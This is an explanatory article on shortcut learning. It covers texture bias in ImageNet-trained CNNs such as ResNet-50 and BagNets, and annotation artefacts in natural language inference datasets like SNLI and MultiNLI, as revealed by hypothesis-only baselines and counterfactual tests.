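# Texture bias in image classifiers and annotation artefacts in language datasets: the evidence for shortcut learning

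## Two failures and the idea of a shortcut

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a model scores well on its test by relying on a cue its designers did not intend, then makes errors when that cue no longer predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from many fields. In one, a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to tell which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. The two standard examples, one involving photographs and the other pairs of sentences, date from 2018.

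In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the skin of an elephant, using style transfer, a technique that keeps the contours of one image and takes the surface pattern from another. A person still sees a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next guesses were the indri (a lemur) and the black swan, and these three answers took up practically all the probability, leaving almost none for any kind of cat. Yet the same network classified both source images correctly, putting "tabby cat" first for the untouched photograph, at 71.1%, and "Indian elephant" first for a close-up of elephant skin, at 81.4%.

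*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) examines a task in which a model must classify how a second sentence relates to a first. In one example, the first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the second, which contradicts it, is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader who saw only the second sentence could make a decent guess that it was a contradiction, because the people who wrote these sentences often used a negation when they needed a false statement. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone, where words like "not" were the kind of clue available, and it picked the right label far more often than chance.

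### What the image classifier computes

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image's grid of pixel values through a long series of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. This produces a new grid that records how strongly each patch matches the filter's pattern. The weights stay the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a diagonal edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. Later layers apply their own filters to the grids from earlier layers. At some points the network also pools, which means it keeps one value, such as the largest, from each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the grid and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the image.

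The first filters of ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced, cover 7 × 7 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Each number they produce depends on that patch and on nothing outside it. The patch is the number's receptive field, and it grows with depth. It is 11 pixels across after the first pooling step, 19 after the next 3 × 3 filter, and wider than the whole image in the last layers. At the end the network averages each of its final grids over all positions and converts the averages into scores for 1,000 classes. (ResNets also contain "shortcut connections", which add a block's input to its output. These have nothing to do with shortcut learning.)

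This design does not determine which properties of an object the network will use. A wide receptive field lets the network take in the outline of a whole cat, but it could also detect patches of fur in many places and average them. Before 2018 many researchers assumed that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues hypothesised instead that texture matters more. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same across it, such as fur or elephant skin. By this definition, one bottle is an object, but many bottles side by side form a texture. Global shape is the overall arrangement and outline of an object. Local shape is the contours within a small part, such as an ear, and a network could be good at recognising one kind of shape but poor at the other.

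### Photographs that workers checked, sentences that workers wrote

The network learned its classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The whole collection held over 14 million images in 2014, but "trained on ImageNet" typically refers to a smaller benchmark from 2012, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built this benchmark in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking models during development, and 100,000 test images. The organisers took class names from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and typed them into image search engines in several languages to find more images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then confirmed that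 each photograph showed the right object. The organisers rechecked 1,500 test images and found only five errors.

Workers had a larger part in the language datasets, because they wrote half of every example. The task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) wanted far more examples than earlier NLI datasets offered, so they used Mechanical Turk to build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. A worker saw a caption without the photograph and wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running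 through a field", the instructions gave the example answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch."

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four other workers each chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels are right given both sentences, but because the four workers always saw the premise, it doesn't show whether the label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

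Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed with MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. They thought photo captions were too narrow, so they drew premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. Their 387 workers received much the same three requests. MultiNLI's "matched" test set uses the five genres that appear in training, and its "mismatched" test set uses the other five. The mismatched premises therefore come from different sources, but the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses under similar instructions, so a habit of writing negations can carry over. Both datasets have stayed in use longer than the models of their day, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

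### Training and the usual test

Image classifiers and NLI models learn in much the same way. For an input $x$ the last layer produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss on that example is $-\ln p_y$. The loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. Each training step averages this loss over a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it. He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps. The loss depends only on the correct class and the probability given to it, not on which part of the input produced that probability. A network that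 recognises an elephant by its skin therefore has the same loss as one that recognises it by its trunk and outline, if both give the correct class the same probability.

Designers then measure accuracy on examples held back from training. These usually come from the same source as the training data, which makes the measurement an in-distribution test. The ImageNet organisers used the same search strategy to gather their training, validation and test photographs. Bowman and colleagues split a single pool of sentence pairs into parts that shared no captions. Such a test detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect one that relies on a cue the held-back examples share.

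### When a cue is a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut by sorting decision rules, which are ways of assigning labels to inputs. Many possible rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Of the rules that pass this in-distribution test, some still work as intended under new conditions, while others, called shortcuts, break down. The word also refers to the cue such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in training and test data from the same source but fails when conditions change.

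They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the objects moved, because it had learned location. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on the in-distribution test cannot distinguish these rules. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. The paper notes that a CNN could not have taken this shortcut because of its architecture. The shortcuts a model takes therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

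A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that the task is not meant to test. The term describes only the data, whereas a shortcut also involves a model that exploits the link or could exploit it. A dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores.

A hypothetical example shows why the usual test rewards the wrong model. Suppose a task has two possible labels. In both the training and test data, a cue agrees with the label in 90% of items, while the intended feature agrees in only 85%, perhaps because some photographs are blurry and some labels are wrong. A model that uses only the cue scores 90% on the in-distribution test and a model that uses only the intended feature scores 85%, so choosing the higher score selects the cue-only model. If both models are then tested on data where the cue agrees with the label in only 10% of items, the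 cue-only model scores 10%, much worse than random guessing, and the other model still scores 85%.

A model that has learned both the cue and the intended feature can still fail when the cue changes. Suppose the cue and the feature make their mistakes independently. They then point to different labels in 22% of the original items, with the cue right in 13.5% and the feature right in 8.5%. Following the cue whenever the two disagree therefore gives the highest accuracy on these items. A model that combines both in the best possible way gives the same answers as the cue-only model, so its accuracy is also 90% before the change and 10% after it. Its cross-entropy loss on the original items is lower (about 0.22 against 0.33), because it can be more confident when cue and feature agree. Training therefore does reward the model for learning the intended feature, but this cannot be seen from its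 accuracy.

### Accident or property

The negation and the elephant skin have different origins. A sentence can contradict another without using "not", as the pets on the couch contradict the running dogs. Negation became linked to contradiction because workers had to invent false sentences quickly. Gururangan and colleagues use the term annotation artefacts for patterns like this, which annotators' instructions or working habits leave in a dataset and which reveal the label. These patterns can arise even when every example is labelled correctly. The bamboo seller's sentence is a contradiction, but the sample as a whole contains too many contradictions of that sort.

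Elephant skin, on the other hand, is a real feature of elephants, and it is good evidence of one in nearly any collection of photographs. ImageNet's classes also include 120 breeds of dog, for which the coat can be as informative as the outline. Whether texture counts as "spurious" depends on the task. A rule based on skin and fur is a fair solution for sorting holiday photographs by animal, but a poor one for recognising objects the way people do, or for recognising them in drawings. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and human participants in the 2018 experiments were told that the conflicting images had no right or wrong answer.

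Some cues fall between the two. Cows graze on grass, so the link between them is not an accident of data collection. But few people would count grass as part of what makes something a cow, and classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach.

### Sufficient, preferred, needed

In 2025 and 2026 researchers reopened the question of whether CNNs favour texture at all. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a cue. A cue is sufficient if a model given only that cue can predict the label well above chance. It is preferred if the model follows it when another cue points to a different label. It is needed if the model loses accuracy when the cue is removed from ordinary inputs.

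In the invented task, two models with the same preference for the cue can lose very different amounts of accuracy when it is removed. The cue and the intended feature are each sufficient alone, giving 90% and 85% accuracy. A conflict test cannot distinguish the cue-only model from the model that combines both, because both always follow the cue. The in-distribution test cannot distinguish them either, because both score 90%. Without the cue, the cue-only model can only guess and scores 50%, a loss of 40 points, while the combining model can use the intended feature and scores 85%, a loss of 5.

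The cat in elephant skin is therefore evidence that ResNet-50 relies more on texture than on shape when the two conflict. It doesn't show how well the network would classify an ordinary cat photograph with the fur smoothed out. Similarly, the classifier that never received a premise is evidence that the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, but not of what a model does with the premise when it has one.

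## Classifiers shown only part of the input

A partial-input classifier tests whether a cue is sufficient. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples. For NLI, they usually keep the hypothesis and delete the premise.

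Experimenters compare the classifier's accuracy with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. If the part of the input that the model receives held no information about the label, no model could reliably beat this baseline on new examples. A model that beats it by a clear margin is therefore using a cue in that part.

Deleting the premises from a finished NLI model's test examples would be quicker than training a new model on hypotheses alone, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains that the results would be hard to interpret. The finished model was not trained on hypotheses without premises, so its answers might reflect how it handles unfamiliar input. Training a new model avoids this problem, but the experiment then measures the dataset and the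 new model, not the full-input model that people use.

### Stories without beginnings, questions without pictures

The NLI results had a close precedent in a test of common sense about stories. Workers on Mechanical Turk read the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and wrote two endings, only one of which fitted. A model must pick the ending that fits. The designers had the same worker write both endings, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer, and they checked that nine simple baselines scored close to chance (50%). For about a year, no published system scored above 60%.

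In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) gave a simple linear classifier the endings without the story. It reached 72.4% accuracy, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time. Its features were the length of the ending, short sequences of characters, and short sequences of words with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part-of-speech tag. Wrong endings were slightly shorter than right ones (8.47 words against 8.75) and had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

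A classifier of the same design could also tell two sorts of coherent ending apart with 68.5% accuracy: those by workers who had written the whole story, and those by workers who had only added a last sentence to somebody else's. Since both sorts make sense, the difference between them must come from the writing task, rather than from the kind of incoherence that might have helped the classifier identify wrong endings.

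In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) gives the example of questions that begin "what color is the". Models learn that "white" is a likely answer and rely on this more than on the picture, so they lose much of their accuracy when the common answers in the test set differ from those in the training set. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) addresses this by adding to the dataset, for each question, a similar picture with a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

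### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where always choosing the most common label scores 35.4% and 35.2%. The small drop on the mismatched set fits the idea that workers' writing habits carry over from one genre to another.

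To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{class})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together. The denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. With three equally common labels, a word found only in contradictions has a PMI with contradiction of ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value. A rare word can reach this value by chance, for example if it occurs only three times, all in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count of a word with a label. The rare word's counts become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.02. A word with 3,000 occurrences, 2,400 of them in contradictions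 and the rest evenly split, only drops from 0.88 to 0.82.

The words that came out on top suggest how the workers went about their task:

- Entailed hypotheses contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which a worker could put in place of a dog, a guitar or a beach. Vague quantities such as "some" and "at least" replaced exact numbers.
- Neutral hypotheses contained details that were plausible but absent from the premise, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", and gave reasons with "because".
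- Contradictions contained "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing. "Cat" was another, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs.

None of the five words most typical of SNLI's contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them, so the classifier must have combined many cues to score 67%. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, also looked for short phrases, including phrases with gaps, and found for instance that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They then trained a classifier whose only input was phrases of up to three words that occurred with one label more than half the time. It scored 64.4% on SNLI, nearly as high as fastText, while a version limited to single words scored 60.2%.

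The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral. Many workers probably produced true sentences by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

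Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The sample answers about two dogs in a field replaced "dogs" with "animals", dropped the number, mentioned the outdoors and added a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues later found all of these patterns in the data, and they think the example likely primed the workers. The match is consistent with that explanation, but they did not compare workers who had seen different examples, and "outdoors" is a natural word to use about holiday photos.

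### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much these cues helped existing NLI models, which received both sentences. They called a test example "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" otherwise, and tested three leading models on each group. The Decomposable Attention Model, which compares words across the two sentences, scored 84.7% on SNLI overall, 92.4% on the easy examples and 69.4% on the hard ones. The corresponding scores on matched MultiNLI were 72.0%, 85.3% and 55.8%. The other two models showed similar gaps, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artefacts.

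The models also did more than rely on fastText's cues. A model that copied fastText's answers would score 100% on the easy examples and 0% on the hard ones, far below the actual 69.4%. The 23-point gap would be expected if the model used the hypothesis cues together with the premise. But some or all of the gap could arise without those cues, because examples with unusual hypotheses may be difficult for other reasons, such as ambiguous labels.

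Stronger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model that learns from a large amount of ordinary text before it is trained on NLI. It scored 91.7% on SNLI overall and 82.7% on the hard examples that Gururangan and colleagues released. In the same comparison, the Decomposable Attention Model scored 85.8% and 72.0%.

Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons why removing the easy examples doesn't repair the dataset well. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue that the label is not contradiction. It also removes examples of things a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the patterns across the labels instead.

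### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of experiment on ten datasets. They trained an existing NLI neural network to label hypotheses alone. Workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI. In five other datasets, people only judged pairs from elsewhere, and in the remaining three, researchers automatically converted data from other language tasks into NLI pairs. The table orders the datasets by size. Accuracies are on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are on the matched development set because the test labels were not public.

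| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Approximate size | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Automatic conversion | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Automatic conversion | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | People judged pairs | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
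| SciTail | People judged pairs | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | People judged pairs | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People judged pairs | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | People judged pairs | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network beat the majority-class baseline on six datasets. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by workers. Its accuracy was about twice the baseline on SNLI and more than one and a half times the baseline on MultiNLI. This supports the idea that asking people to invent sentences for a given label leaves strong cues in the text. Cues also have other sources, since the network gained 21 points on SPR, about as many as on MultiNLI, and nobody wrote SPR's hypotheses to fit a label.

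Poliak and colleagues looked into where the gains came from and found different kinds of cues in different datasets. In SNLI, the cues were mostly words that gave away the label. For example, all 52 hypotheses in their count that contained "Nobody" were contradictions. In FN+, a program had created the hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced bad grammar ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly, 50 entailed and 50 not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others, so the network could have learned to spot ungrammatical sentences.

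SPR is harder to judge. Its hypotheses make claims such as whether a participant in an event was sentient, and the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues treat this use of background knowledge as a different category from give-away words, because it isn't wrong in language understanding, even if it defeats the purpose of a test of how two sentences relate. A high partial-input score doesn't show which cue the model found, so the cue itself has to be examined, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, also points out.

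### Photographs without their layout

Vision researchers removed information about where things are in the image, since a photograph has no premise to delete. A model would need that information to recognise an object by its global shape.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a way to generate new samples of a texture. They passed an image through VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and recorded the response $F_{ik}$ of each filter $i$ at each position $k$ in a layer. They then summarised the layer in a table called a Gram matrix, which has one entry for every pair of filters:

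$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

An entry of the matrix is large if filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly in the same places. If a layer has only four positions, and one filter's responses there are 1, 0, 2 and 0 while another's are 1, 0, 0 and 3, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the entry for this pair is their sum, 1. Rearranging the positions reorders the products but doesn't change their sum, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

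To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the original image. The result looks like more gravel or bark when the original shows those materials, but when the original is an ordinary photograph, small areas look right and the overall arrangement is lost. Researchers still use Gram matrices to measure texture, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

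Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in an ImageNet photograph from a Gram matrix alone. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, the right class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers for 87.7% of images (its top-5 accuracy). The full VGG-19 network scored 88.6% on the same images. Discarding position at that layer therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

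This is weaker evidence for texture than it appears. Based on the sizes of VGG-19's filters and pooling steps, a value in its last pooling layer depends on a region 268 pixels across, and the image is only 224 pixels wide. A single filter response could therefore reflect the outline of an entire animal. The Gram matrix would discard the response's position in the grid but keep the information about the outline.

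### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, avoided this problem by restricting the network's receptive field. Their BagNets modify ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover a single position. The receptive field stops growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version, so even the features in the last layer each depend on a patch no larger than that.

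A BagNet classifies an image in three stages. It turns each small patch $x_i$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(x_i)$. It multiplies these by a set of weights $w_k$ for each class, which gives the amount of evidence that this patch provides for class $k$. Then it averages the evidence over all $N$ patches to get the score for the image:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_k \cdot f(x_i)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an image has four patches, whose evidence for "tench" (a large fish) is 8, 0, 0 and 0, and whose evidence for "goldfish" is 1, 2, 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the model classifies the image as "tench" because of one patch. The result doesn't depend on the order of the patches or on whether they fit together. Brendel and Bethge remark that for such a model, five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

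The BagNets were trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The version with 17-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, the CNN that started the deep learning boom in 2012. The version with 33-pixel patches reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a CNN that can use the whole image. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image and a 17-pixel patch about 0.6%, so a classifier can mostly solve ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts. Earlier methods that counted local features, largely hand-designed, had reached about 75%.

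Because the score is an average, one can look up which patches contributed to it. In the invented example, the patch that scored 8 showed fingers. BagNets often recognise a tench by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise a book jacket by its lettering, which leads to mistakes with T-shirts, and a bridegroom by the place where suit meets neck. Fingers are a shortcut by almost any standard. But the networks also used animals' legs, and flamingos' beaks and animals' eyes, which are local shapes rather than textures. Much of the evidence lay along the edges of objects. BagNets show that local features are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not how much of that accuracy comes from texture and how much from local shape.

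Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary CNNs work in the same way. In a BagNet, hiding two distant parts of an image lowers the score by the sum of the drops from hiding each part alone. They masked patches separately and together in several standard networks, and found that VGG-16 behaved almost like this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on photographs jumbled by texture synthesis. This test favoured VGG-16, because the synthesis method is designed to preserve the feature statistics of a VGG network and does not work properly for ResNets.

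In another experiment they hid the 100 squares (8 × 8 pixels each) that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches had marked as most important, about an eighth of the image. The average probability that each network gave to its leading class fell to 0.19 for VGG-16, 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for the deeper ResNet-152. All these networks depended on many of the same places as the BagNet, but the deeper ones could make more use of what remained. The evidence that full CNNs work like BagNets is therefore fairly good for VGG-16 and weaker for ResNets, including the one that classified the cat image as an elephant.

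### Could ignore the premise, or does?

For NLI, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a high partial-input score supports claims about models that see the full input. They compare a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat to get the answers right if the relevant context is missing, but may well learn to do the task properly when given the full input.

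Researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once on hypotheses alone (70% accuracy) and once on full pairs (91%). They then selected test examples that seemed likely to contain artefacts because the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled them correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which a girl walked an ox through a lush green field. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

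They wrote 300 such examples for SNLI, 50 for each possible change of label. To check the labels, one researcher labelled the examples without seeing the labels the other had assigned. The full-input model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six changes. It got only 42% right for neutral examples that became entailments, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. The average over all six is about 73%. The model also got about 75% right on another 300 examples, from a related task in which a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. A word-counting classifier with access to the full input got 16% of the SNLI examples and 24.3% of the others right, so the edits had not simply introduced new give-away words.

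This model clearly used the premise, but its accuracy was 18 points lower than on ordinary SNLI examples, and in some cases it stayed confident in the old label. The title's "they don't" is too strong for these results. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that the model overcomes the artefacts in many cases, but not all.

Elazar and colleagues ran a larger and cruder test on ten datasets. They replaced each premise with one from a random other example, so that the two sentences were usually unrelated and the correct label became "neutral". They then counted how often a model that had originally answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. On MultiNLI, the models they trained changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases. DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest, had an accuracy of 91% on the normal test but kept its answer in 31% of cases when the premise was replaced.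 On RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, every model changed its answer at least 97% of the time.

These results are compatible with those of Srikanth and Rudinger because they come from different data. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its premises are all captions about men, women and dogs, and two random captions often contradict each other. The swapped premises are also easier to notice than careful edits. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass the test.

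They add a comparison between the partial-input score and the full model's behaviour. Where a partial-input classifier beat the majority class by less than 10 points, full-input models nearly always responded to the swap. Where it did much better, their behaviour varied widely. The partial-input score was high on both MultiNLI and SQuAD2.0, a test of questions about a paragraph. The models often ignored the premise on MultiNLI, but on SQuAD2.0 they changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when the paragraph no longer fitted the question.

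The behaviour can change even when the data stay the same. GPT-3, an early large language model, responded to 92.9% of the swaps on MultiNLI when given only instructions. When the prompt included three sets of solved examples, it responded to 62.0%, although its ordinary accuracy went up. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark.

Researchers now apply the same distinction to AI models that act as judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies judges that look for the error in a record of another system's actions. It treats a partial-input classifier's success as proof that a cue exists, but not that the judge uses it. To test whether the judge uses the cue, it edits the record to move the cue but not the error.

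### When the classifier fails

A low partial-input score is also easy to overinterpret, because a classifier can fail to use information that its input contains. The DPR dataset in the table above tests what pronouns refer to. Its premises are sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypotheses replace the pronoun with a noun, correctly or not. One hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a person can tell is wrong without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues expected a hypothesis-only model to do particularly well on a dataset built this way. Their network did not learn to use the information in the hypotheses, however, and scored 50%, no better than the majority class.

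The four datasets on which the network failed are also the smallest, with at most about 10,000 pairs each, so too little training data could explain the failures just as well as an absence of artefacts. Scores also depend on the classifier. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% from the hypothesis alone, while a much larger pretrained model used by Elazar and colleagues scored 61.7%.

Feng and colleagues showed that even a perfect partial-input classifier would miss some artefacts, because a pattern can depend on both parts of the input. They added a code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F) of SNLI examples, and chose them so that the pair of codes determined the label:

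| Code in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so knowing one code leaves all three labels possible. A classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore gains nothing from its code, but a model given both can label every example correctly from the two codes without understanding either sentence.

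To test whether real data contain anything similar, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. The classifier used BERT, a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa. The extra word raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, equivalent to correcting 15% of its previous errors. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The classifier wrongly answered "entailment" without the word and correctly answered "contradiction" with it. In the training data, children near a camera were often smiling, and workers had written contradictory hypotheses in which the children were crying.

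Feng and colleagues count the gain as an artefact because they regard the extra noun as useless to a person. This seems right for at most part of the 15%, which probably also reflects weak but legitimate evidence. Someone told that a caption mentions a camera might also guess that the boy is smiling. In another of their examples, the noun "train" is a weak but real reason to believe the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys". The invented codes illustrate the logical point without this difficulty.

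The same limitation affects filtered datasets. For SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a situation, the designers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, soon solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering can make a dataset just difficult enough to defeat the classifiers used to filter it, while leaving cues that only a stronger model can detect.

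## Where the correlations in the data come from

A cue that predicts the label may be one writer's habit or a habit that many writers share. When researchers split a dataset at random, each writer's examples usually end up in both the training set and the test set, so a model can gain accuracy by learning to recognise who wrote an example.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for annotators' personal habits in three datasets for which they knew who had written each example. One was MultiNLI, and the other two were much smaller sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA covers scientific facts and has 5,457 examples by 84 workers, while CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge and has 11,096 examples by 132 workers. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

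They first trained BERT with and without the writer's identifier added to each example. The identifier raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the last gain could be chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the writer from the text. Its F1 score, which measures how completely and accurately it picked out a writer's examples, was between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's top five.

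Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on new writers. Each time, they held out all the examples by a group of five less productive workers, trained the model on everyone else's, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, the difference ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and on MultiNLI from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5.

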